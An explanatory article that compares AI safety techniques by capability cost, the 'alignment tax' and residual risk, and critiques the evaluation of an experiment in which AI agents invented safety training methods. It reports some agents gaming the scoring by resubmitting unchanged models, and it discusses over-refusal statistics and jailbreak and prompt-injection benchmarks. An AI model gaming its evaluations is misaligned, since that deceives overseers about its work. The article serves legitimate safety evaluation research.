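# Comparing AI safety techniques by capability, cost and residual risk

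## What is being compared, and what counts as a cost

AI safety techniques are methods for making an AI system less likely to cause harm, whether because someone asks it for something dangerous or because it behaves in ways its developers don't want. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, developers can retrain the model, put filters around it, or alter its internal states while it runs. Any of these can change how well the model does its ordinary work. Each also takes time and money, and leaves some chance of harm, called the residual risk. Researchers call the extra cost the alignment tax, or safety tax.

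### Four families of technique

Safety fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on a small set of chosen examples. Some sets pair harmful requests with refusals, while others show the model reasoning about whether a request is harmful before it answers. The developer pays for the data and training once, but any loss of ability caused by the training persists whenever the model is used.

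Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's judgements of its outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked competing outputs. The team trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward for training GPT-3 further. Here too, nearly all the labour and computation come before release.

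A classifier is a separate program that scores each request, each answer or both, and blocks whatever crosses a threshold, without changing the language model itself. Its cost recurs with every use, as extra computation and as false refusals (blocks of harmless requests). Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested an early, related method at the AI company Anthropic. They measured how much the model's internal activity on a request differed from its typical activity in helpful conversations. A filter could then reject the outliers, with few or no harmful examples to learn from.

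Activation steering changes the model's internal numerical states as it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one or more layers. It needs no retraining and adds little computation. Its main drawback is possible side effects on tasks unrelated to safety, because those tasks use the same internal states.

Every one of these has a strength setting: more or fewer rounds of training, a stricter or looser threshold, a longer or shorter vector.

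### The alignment tax and its three parts

*Alignment Tax*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, defines the tax as the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people intend), compared with building an unaligned one. Developer time, computation and lost performance all count. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a total loss of performance, which makes the aligned system useless.

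Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

The performance tax is a drop in what the system can do compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with safety restrictions conservative enough to get in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though Leike warns that this is only a correlation. For benchmark scores, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the tax as a subtraction:

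$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

The capability cost is the change in Φ, the score on a set of general tests, from the model before safety training (θ_pre) to the model after it (θ_safe). It is positive when the score falls.

Leike prefers to measure the drop in score by how much more computation the aligned model needs per answer to get back to the old score. If it always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He adds that generating four answers on a tenth of tasks would be a 40% tax, but by the rule he used for two answers it should be 30%, because the model would have generated one of the four anyway.

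The development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, though he calls this pretty rough. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. If Leike's guess is roughly right, most of the money went on people, code and experiments. He also thinks that most of the development cost does not depend on the size of the model.

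The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. For GPT-3, collecting data, training and evaluating took about nine months in total. By the time Leike wrote, reusing code and data had cut this to about three months. He did not expect the delay to stay this short, because more capable models would eventually need different techniques.

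Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already made nearly the same distinctions as Leike, comparing an AI system with its rivals on performance, cost and date. His "cost" includes operating a system as well as building it, which matters for classifiers because their main expense recurs with each request. In Leike's scheme, that expense fits only under performance, as extra computation per answer, so listing running cost separately is simpler.

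### Paying the tax or reducing it

In a 2020 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate so that nobody loses out by paying. The other is to reduce it, either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align.

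The size of the tax developers will accept depends on the setting. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common picture in which a developer will give up only so much usefulness and picks the safety measures with the most gain per unit of cost, but it adds that real developers do not necessarily choose this way. Leike thinks that a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch suppliers easily. He would accept a far higher tax for AI systems that do alignment research. If the computation for that research would come to 1% of the cost of developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

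Most of the technical papers take the second approach. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), for instance, reports that its reinforcement-learning method makes models safer with minimal loss in maths, coding and instruction-following.

### The first measurements

Early results suggested that how much a safety technique reduces a language model's capability depends on the model's size. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested one of the simplest interventions, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt lowered small models' scores on language and coding tests but made little difference to large models' scores.

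Ouyang and colleagues then found a clear tax on a large model, InstructGPT. After RLHF, the 175-billion-parameter version (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training) scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. To counter this, they mixed in updates from GPT-3's original training task, predicting ordinary text, during RLHF. The scores below are on a 100-point scale, and "with examples" means the prompt included a few solved cases.

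| Test, 175B models | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), with examples | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, without examples | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), with examples | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English translation, with examples | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
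| HellaSwag (completing a passage), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy worked completely in the first row and hardly at all in the fourth, where the repaired model still scores little more than half as high as GPT-3. So the size of the tax depended on the test and even on how the prompt presented it. Training also took twice as long at the mixing ratio the team chose, so the remedy replaced part of a performance tax with a development tax.

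Bai and colleagues trained models of various sizes to be both helpful and harmless, and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. Small models scored much lower after this training, a loss the researchers call a severe alignment tax. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, models with the training beat those without it when the prompt held no solved examples, and matched them when it did. The researchers warned that extrapolating from alignment research on small models alone could be misleading. They also cautioned that their training data may have suited the large models better, because all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models.

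For a while this seemed to answer the question, at least for large models. The question reopened in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) reported that safety fine-tuning made these models reason less accurately.

### Is some tax unavoidable?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable in artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He pictured a dial running from "more safe but less capable" to the reverse. Testing a system before release takes staff and computing time that could have gone into building the next one. A system that must wait for people to understand and approve its plans acts more slowly, and one without open internet access or money can do less. Byrnes granted that some testing also helps capability, because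 developers learn how their system is doing, but testing beyond a certain amount only takes resources away from capability. He objected to rejecting a proposal merely because it comes with a dial, and thought it more useful to ask how much capability the proposal gives up.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from September 2024, is more hopeful. It argues that some techniques shift the whole trade-off curve, making a system both safer and more capable than its unaligned counterpart. Its example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and so much more useful that every leading laboratory adopted it, presumably for commercial reasons. The essay concedes that choices between a little more safety and a little more performance would remain.

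That concession brings the two positions close together. Byrnes is talking about turning the dial on a given system, while the essay is about finding a better system to put the dial on. Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" cause, which rules out fine-tuning without a loss by definition. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no drop, so a gain counts as zero rather than as the negative tax that the plain subtraction given earlier would allow.

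The measured tax also depends on what the aligned model is compared with. One commenter on the essay doubted that RLHF's gains came from its safety component, since a model whose raters rewarded only helpfulness would probably be more capable still. The early papers give this objection some support. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training and let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests, so its benchmark losses and its popularity with users are weak evidence about the tax from harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues did train for harmlessness, and found it in tension with helpfulness. Their preference models, which predict people's rankings, scored far below chance on harmlessness comparisons when trained only on helpfulness data, and vice versa. The tension was weaker in larger models. When the team gave harmlessness ten times its original weight, accuracy on helpfulness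 fell by 7.4% in a model of 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one of 52 billion. RLHF can therefore have a negative tax compared with a raw pretrained model and a positive one compared with a model trained only to be helpful.

Whether alignment training appears to improve or reduce performance can also depend on the measure. InstructGPT lost 18 points on SQuADv2 before the remedy, yet raters preferred the finished model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models on culturally sensitive questions and found that refusals rose with each stage of alignment training. On the questions the models did answer, the average accuracy score was about 0.48 for untuned models and 0.66 for fully tuned ones. The training therefore looks like a loss if refusals are counted but a gain if only the answers are scored. Part of that gain may come from tuned models declining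 questions they would have got wrong.

Another commenter pointed out that alignment work might make today's models more useful on average even if a safe version of some far more powerful future system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. The benchmark results from RLHF on chatbots are evidence about the first claim but only very weak evidence about the second, which is closer to what worried Byrnes.

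### The Pareto frontier

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the trade-offs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to get harmful output that succeed, so lower is better.

| Option (invented figures) | Score on ordinary tasks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% |
| B | 76% | 5% |
| C | 74% | 10% |

B dominates C, meaning that it is better in both columns. Nobody who cares only about these two measures should pick C. A is more capable than B but less safe, so the choice between them depends on how much the person choosing values four points of ability. A and B make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

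Byrnes's dial corresponds to moving between A and B. If a new training recipe raised B's score to 82% and left its attack success rate at 5%, that would be a negative tax, and A would drop off the frontier. The frontier also depends on which columns the table has. If the table had a column for cost per answer, and B relied on a classifier that added a fifth to that cost while C added nothing, C would be back on the frontier.

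Since a technique's strength can be adjusted, each technique produces a curve of such points. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) traces two of these curves for Qwen, Alibaba's language model. It trained the model to give less weight to power as a value, once by fine-tuning on examples and once by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It saved six checkpoints from each run and plotted progress towards the target against side effects on the model's other values. The two methods' curves lay in different regions of the plot, so the result of comparing one checkpoint from each would have depended heavily on where the two runs happened to stop.

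## Setting up a fair comparison

For a comparison of safety techniques to mean much, researchers first have to choose a baseline, define the safety target, set each technique's budget, decide where training runs stop, and hold back some tests for the end. A large experiment from August 2026 shows what can go right and wrong at each step. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent about 1,600 safety training methods and judged them all by the same rules.

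### The rules of the experiment

Chen and colleagues did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions an attacker hid in a document or web page). For each failure, they picked one open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

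An agent would read earlier papers, propose a method, write it up before seeing any result, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring model read the agents' code to enforce them.

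For each failure, the agents had three to five benchmarks to optimise. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores but never saw the test questions. The held-out test was one further benchmark, and the agents did not know it would be used. A method also had to pass a capability check on three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and IFEval (instructions, such as word limits, that a program can verify).

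### The baseline and the safety target

The baseline was the same model before the agents' training. Its developer had already trained it to follow instructions, so any gain is what the new method adds to that earlier training.

Studies use other baselines to measure different things. *The Safety Operator* (2026) counts a setting as an improvement only if it beats a written safety prompt on both attack success and false refusals, which is a tougher standard than beating no protection. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares SafeLoRA, a variant meant to preserve safety, with plain LoRA on the same data, which separates the effect of the safety feature from the effect of fine-tuning. On Llama, Meta's family of open models, SafeLoRA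 improved safety but consistently lowered capability. Some researchers start from a model with its refusals removed, which leaves far more room for improvement.

Chen and colleagues also chose their models for having room to improve. For each failure, they considered only models that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on all of its safety benchmarks, and picked the one with the most to gain. This is sensible when looking for fixes, but a developer whose model is already fairly good should expect smaller gains.

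The safety target needs a narrow definition. In this experiment, "deception" means that a model under pressure makes a false statement despite having the correct information. Chen and colleagues point out that lying when instructed to is a different mechanism. A fix for one may not work on the other, so two papers that both report less deception may have addressed different problems.

A safety score can also improve because a model produces babble, which looks harmless because it gives a judge nothing to object to. In their larger runs, Chen and colleagues rejected models that babbled measurably more than the baseline. They counted a response as babble if it had fewer than three words or if distinct words made up less than 40% of it.

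To put gains from different benchmarks on one scale, they used the headroom closed:

$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The best possible score is 1, so a method that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 of the headroom, and one that raises it from 0.60 to 0.62 closes 0.02/0.40 = 0.05. A fraction of zero means no change, and a negative fraction means that training made the model worse.

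If the score is the share of good answers, the headroom closed is the share of bad answers that the method removed. It is therefore a poor measure of residual risk. Closing half the headroom leaves a model that started at 0.60 with 20% bad answers, and one that started at 0.95 with 2.5%.

Suppose one method achieved the two gains just calculated, 0.75 and 0.05, on two benchmarks. Their arithmetic mean is 0.40, and their geometric mean, the square root of 0.75 × 0.05, is 0.19. A second method that closes 0.25 of the headroom on each benchmark has a mean of 0.25 by either measure. The first method therefore ranks higher by arithmetic mean but lower by geometric mean.

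With an arithmetic mean, a large gain on an easy benchmark can make up for no gain on a hard one. Chen and colleagues instead used a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve on every benchmark, and gave a method zero if its result on any benchmark was at or below the baseline. This makes it harder to score well by exploiting the quirks of a single test, but the total then depends largely on the hardest benchmark. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, yet scored only 26% overall, so it must have closed less than 10% on the remaining benchmark. An arithmetic mean would have given about 36%.

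These are the winning scores Chen and colleagues report, with the way each held-out benchmark differed from the ones the agents optimised:

| Failure | Model trained | Headroom closed | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a proxy for the goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
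| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Another regulation, same benchmark |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Other games, same benchmark |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Checking summaries |
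| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Repeated pushback from the user |

### An equal budget

Every method got the same half hour of training. This is mostly fair, but the size of the budget also determines which techniques can compete. Reinforcement learning was the main method in only 2 of the 1,601 proposals, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the time limit. Their results therefore can't show how reinforcement learning compares with supervised fine-tuning, the main method in 56% of proposals.

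Equal training time isn't enough if one technique gets more tuning than another. Research on LoRA, outside AI safety, shows how much this can distort a ranking. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tested a LoRA variant called PiSSA with the learning rate (the size of each training step) fixed at a low value, and its accuracy never exceeded 16.1% at any batch size. Once every method had a well-tuned learning rate, plain LoRA and its variants behaved similarly. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that several variants do well at very low learning rates, but that only one clearly beat plain LoRA on a standard set of language tests when each ran at its best rate. Someone who tested only at a single low rate could have credited several variants with gains that were mostly due to plain LoRA being badly tuned.

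Safety work has the same problem. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs a model's safety failures by fine-tuning it. The agent had 30 rounds to adjust its settings and data, while one baseline, a random mixture of the same data, got one set of hand-tuned settings and five mixtures. Some of A3's lead may come from the extra tuning. When Zhang and colleagues moved from Qwen to Llama 3.1, the settings they had used for Qwen cut the baseline's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 46% to 12%, and they left it out of that comparison. They reasonably take this as a reason to automate the choice of settings, but a fair test would also have retuned the baseline for Llama.

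The largest imbalance in the August 2026 experiment was between agents and people. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented each idea, trained the model with three different random seeds, and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

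The researchers, however, never saw a score, so they could not revise their ideas. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases its score upwards. The scoring also put first attempts at a disadvantage, because an idea got zero if it left even one benchmark unchanged or failed the capability check. On reward hacking and social bias, all nine human ideas scored zero. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

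Anthropic's summary of the work shows a starker contrast for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. However, the 85% is an average over the winners of several runs, while the 20% is an average over all six human ideas. In the main run, on safety scores alone, the agents' best result was 82% and the humans' best was 68%.

In a better-matched test, agents in 30 fresh runs started from a human idea, while agents in another 30 chose their own direction. Both groups then used the same search and scored about the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Much of the agents' advantage over the humans probably also came from being able to try again.

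### One setting or the whole curve

Suppose technique A is safer than technique B but reduces capability more. If each was tested at only one strength setting, we can't tell whether A is the better technique or B was set too low.

Applying a technique more strongly does not always make the model safer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used activation steering on reasoning models and got the best result at a strength of 2.0, where one model gave 40.8% fewer unsafe outputs and kept 97.7% of its general accuracy. Weaker steering had little effect, and at 2.5 part of the safety gain disappeared. A comparison at 1.0 or 2.5 would therefore have underestimated the method.

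The right setting can also depend on the task. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha \cdot L_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot L_{\text{utility}}$$

A larger α puts more weight on safety and less on the task. In coding, a fairly wide range of α values improved the task score with little loss of safety. In maths, the usable range was narrow, and safety fell sharply outside it. A value of α chosen on coding tasks could make the same technique look poor on maths.

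One remedy is to fix the safety level and compare what each technique gives up to reach it. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports two versions of one steering method that both cut the rate of insecure code to 0.10. The version with a higher maximum strength lowered capability by 0.03, while the version with a fixed threshold of 0.2, instead of one the method calibrates itself, solved only 5% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test.

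Zhang and colleagues set A3 a fixed-safety goal. The failure rate had to be below 5%, and the loss on capability benchmarks could be no more than 1%. Among settings that met both conditions, the best was the one least often overcautious with harmless requests. One competing method fine-tuned the model on corrected answers to the prompts that had produced the worst answers. On new kinds of jailbreak, it was overcautious with only 0.9% of harmless requests but failed on 12.7% of harmful ones, above the 5% limit.

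Chen and colleagues instead ran a fixed-budget comparison, which gave every method half an hour and measured how much safety it could reach without failing the capability check. A fixed budget suits a developer with a set amount to spend, while a fixed safety level suits one who has to meet a standard. Fixing the safety level leaves only the costs to compare, but somebody has to choose the level. If two techniques' curves cross, the winner at a 5% failure rate may lose at 1%, and a technique that never reaches the level is excluded however little it costs.

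The fuller remedy is to trace the whole curve by testing a technique at several strengths. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) did this on a small scale for direct preference optimization, using three strength settings. It measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. At the weakest setting, about 24% of outputs were toxic and perplexity was 10.8. The middle setting halved toxicity to about 12% and raised perplexity to 13.2. At the strongest setting, perplexity rose above 14 with very little further reduction in toxicity. Most people would choose the middle setting, but they need the results from the other two to see why.

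Adding a point to a curve requires another round of testing for activation steering or a classifier. For fine-tuning, it usually requires another training run, which is probably why so many papers report only one setting.

Hard limits on side effects can also hide the curve. In a week-long extension of the main experiment, Chen and colleagues had twelve agents train the open 32-billion-parameter model GLM-4-32B against ten kinds of failure at once. A plain geometric mean would have given zero to any method that left one kind unimproved, so the score was the geometric mean over the kinds that improved, multiplied by the share of the ten that improved. A model also failed if it refused harmless requests measurably more often than the baseline.

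The best model that passed had a safety gain of 21.6%, compared with 48.0% for the best model that failed. The model that failed was also safer on nine of the ten failures. Its over-refusal rating was higher, at 1.87 compared with 1.05 on a scale from 1 (none) to 10. Some developers would accept that much extra refusal for more than twice the safety gain. Chen and colleagues report both results, so developers can make that choice themselves, which they couldn't do if the paper reported only the winner.

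### Tests kept back until the end

Picking the best of many settings partly selects for luck, and *The Safety Operator* shows how much luck can matter. It tested an existing steering method, DRO, with a weight against refusals that ranged from 0 to 5,000. During development, 137 of the saved DRO versions beat the written safety prompt on both attack success and false refusals, but only 88 of them still did on held-out test questions. The paper's own method produced 11 versions that beat the prompt during development, and 10 of them still did on the test questions.

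Chen and colleagues held out more than one kind of test. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures, but some of these tests were further from the training targets than others. The prompt-injection test required the model to resist attacks while using tools, which the optimised benchmarks had not required. The power-seeking test only used new games from a benchmark the agents had already been optimising, so its result is weaker evidence of a general change in behaviour.

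For each failure, they then picked the leading method with the best held-out score for two further tests. Because they had used the held-out benchmark to choose the methods, they needed a test that had played no part in the selection. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns of conversation. In audits of one, three and five turns, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure. The methods also kept their gains when the team applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

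Beyond some point, higher benchmark scores stopped predicting better audit results. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A method from the bottom of the leaderboard raised this to 8.1, even though its benchmark score was positive. A method from the middle reached 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. The order of the top few methods on a leaderboard may therefore not mean much, but with only four methods audited per failure, this evidence is suggestive at best, and Chen and colleagues present it as an open question.

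Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the agents have only one benchmark to optimise. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on its own benchmark but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. They conclude that the method had learned superficial features of one benchmark. However, their chart also shows the same method closing 69.4% on the held-out benchmark with tools, which complicates that conclusion. If they had relied on that benchmark alone, the method would have appeared to generalise well.

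A larger version with jailbreaks gives clearer evidence. Three teams of eight agents optimised for different benchmarks, one per team, and every team raised its own score. Each team's winning method changed the average score on tests the team had not optimised for by at most 0.03 in either direction. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also made it easy to win by refusing everything. Methods that failed the check for excessive refusals achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement on HarmBench, while those that passed achieved 28.6%.

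Anthropic's earlier study of automated researchers identified the main bottleneck as finding measures that agents can optimise without overfitting to them. Monitoring caught the agents gaming the measure in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method.

One of the most quoted results had a less independent final test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was given an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of that version's safety gap in 60 hours, using just over 2,000 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after full production training, had closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for a Petri audit of ten failures, and the final score came from a Petri audit of the same ten failures. Production training has many other aims. The 65% is impressive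 on that audit, but it can't show that 2,000 examples could replace the rest of the training.

### What a pass/fail capability check lets through

Anthropic's summary also says that the agents found their fixes "without degrading capabilities". The evidence for this is the check on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, so the strength of the claim depends on how small a loss the check can detect.

A test on a limited number of questions gives only an estimate of a model's accuracy. The uncertainty is usually shown as a 95% confidence interval, which extends about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) to either side of accuracy p on n questions. For a baseline model with 70% accuracy on 200 questions, that is 6.35 points. Suppose a method fails only if the new model's interval lies wholly below the baseline's. A method that lowers accuracy to 57% still passes, because the new interval extends 6.86 points each way and the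 two margins add up to 13.21 points, slightly more than the 13-point drop.

Chen and colleagues used this rule, passing a method if the top of its interval was above the bottom of the untrained model's on all three tests. They used 300 questions from MMLU and 200 each from GSM8K and IFEval. For 300 questions and a 70% baseline, the same calculation gives a limit of about 11 points. They estimate that drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points can pass the check, and they say it rules out a collapse in capability but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

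The winning methods still lost some capability. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten, and GSM8K scores for seven, though GSM8K fell 10 points for reward hacking. IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the probability of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The runs shared prompts and some shared a model, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation.

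*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a much sharper test that needs no extra questions. It relies on both models answering the same items. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better, which leaves b items that only the old model got right and c items that only the new one did. If the new model is no worse, b should be about half of b + c, and the chance of a more lopsided split can be calculated as it would be for coin tosses. This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947).

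Suppose a model now fails 24 of 200 items that it used to get right, and gets 6 right that it used to fail. Its accuracy has dropped by 9 points, but the confidence intervals before and after still overlap, so under the overlapping-intervals rule this would count as no loss. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split of 24 to 6 or worse would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so the loss is almost certainly real.

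The drops on IFEval look just as real on this test. A fall of 9.5 points on 200 prompts is a net loss of 19 prompts. Even if the old and new models gave different results on half the prompts, which would be a lot, a loss that large would happen by chance only about 3 or 4 times in 100. That is hard to reconcile with a claim of no degradation. At least five of the ten methods seem to have made their models noticeably worse at following instructions.

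Kübler and colleagues developed the test for models that engineers had compressed to cut running costs. They calculate that, for such models, treating the two scores as independent typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. With enough questions, they could detect a drop of 0.3%. They also suggest leaving out questions on which the two models are unlikely to differ, which nearly halved the size of one benchmark. The same method applies to safety training, but safety training may change more answers than compression does, which would make small losses harder to detect.

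A stricter limit on capability loss doesn't help if the measurement is too imprecise to show whether it was met. Zhang and colleagues allowed A3 a loss of at most 1%, and their table shows MMLU-Pro falling from 52.9% to 52.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of 2.5 points, so the true loss could easily be more than 1%, or there could be no loss at all.

The size of the gap matters more when agents are searching for high scores. If reducing instruction-following makes a model safer, a search through 150 methods will tend to find the ones that reduce instruction-following as much as the check allows. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this explains the drops on IFEval, but the drops are consistent with it.

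Even a precise check covers only the abilities it measures, and Chen and colleagues list this among their limitations. They measured maths, general knowledge and instruction-following, so they may have missed harm to other abilities. The ten failures they studied all had existing benchmarks or automated audits, which they regard as proxies for how a model behaves in real use. As models improve, researchers will need harder benchmarks. The 28 researchers may not represent the strongest in the field, who might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The team also did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

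They also warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research where success is hard to judge. They cite *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which argues that AI agents doing such research will make systematic errors that nobody detects. Reviewers catch the mistakes that are easy to see, so the remaining mistakes are the ones people are worst at spotting.

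## Measuring what a technique does to a model's abilities

The capability check in Chen and colleagues' experiment could have missed a drop of 11 to 13 points. Some safety training lowers scores by far more than that, and the best-known example comes from reasoning models.

### The Safety Tax experiment

In March 2025, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported in *Safety Tax* that training reasoning models on SafeChain made their reasoning worse. SafeChain is a collection of safety examples with long, written-out reasoning. Its creators had reported that training on it made reasoning models safer and also raised their scores on some reasoning benchmarks.

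The researchers started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that others had made by training Qwen on worked reasoning examples. They fine-tuned two versions of it, each with five passes (epochs) through 1,000 safety examples. For one version, the examples were harmful requests from SafeChain. For the other, they came from DirectRefusal, a dataset the researchers built, in which every harmful question is followed by the same brief piece of thinking and then a refusal.

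The team measured reasoning with AIME24 (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 maths problems). They measured safety by asking the model 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen in training and having a moderation model judge the answers. The harmful score is the percentage judged harmful.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
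|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training raised the model's average accuracy by 22.6 points but made it much less safe. DirectRefusal then removed almost all the harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, so the finished model reasoned worse than the ordinary Qwen model it came from. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points and halved the harmful score.

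To compare the two, we can divide the accuracy each one lost by the harm it removed:

$$\text{DirectRefusal: } \frac{63.40-32.49}{60.4-0.8} \approx 0.52 \qquad \text{SafeChain: } \frac{63.40-56.31}{60.4-30.8} \approx 0.24$$

SafeChain looks less than half as expensive per point. But it leaves a harmful score of 30.8, and a developer who can't accept that has to consider moving to DirectRefusal. The move costs another 23.82 points of accuracy and removes another 30.0 points of harm, which is about 0.79 per point, or more than three times SafeChain's price. (The team trained both versions from the same starting model, so this is the difference between two options and not the price of training one model further.)

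These ratios weight every harmful answer equally. The team's example of a harmful question asks what "the f word" is in Spanish, which is much less serious than a request for a weapon. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but no longer found the right word, so at least on that question it lost ability without becoming safer.

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each one moves its score by 3.3 points. SafeChain's 10-point drop on AIME24 amounts to three problems, which account for nearly half of the 7.1-point drop in its average. The pattern holds without AIME24, with capability lost per point of safety gained at 0.19 for SafeChain, 0.55 for DirectRefusal and 0.91 for moving from SafeChain to DirectRefusal.

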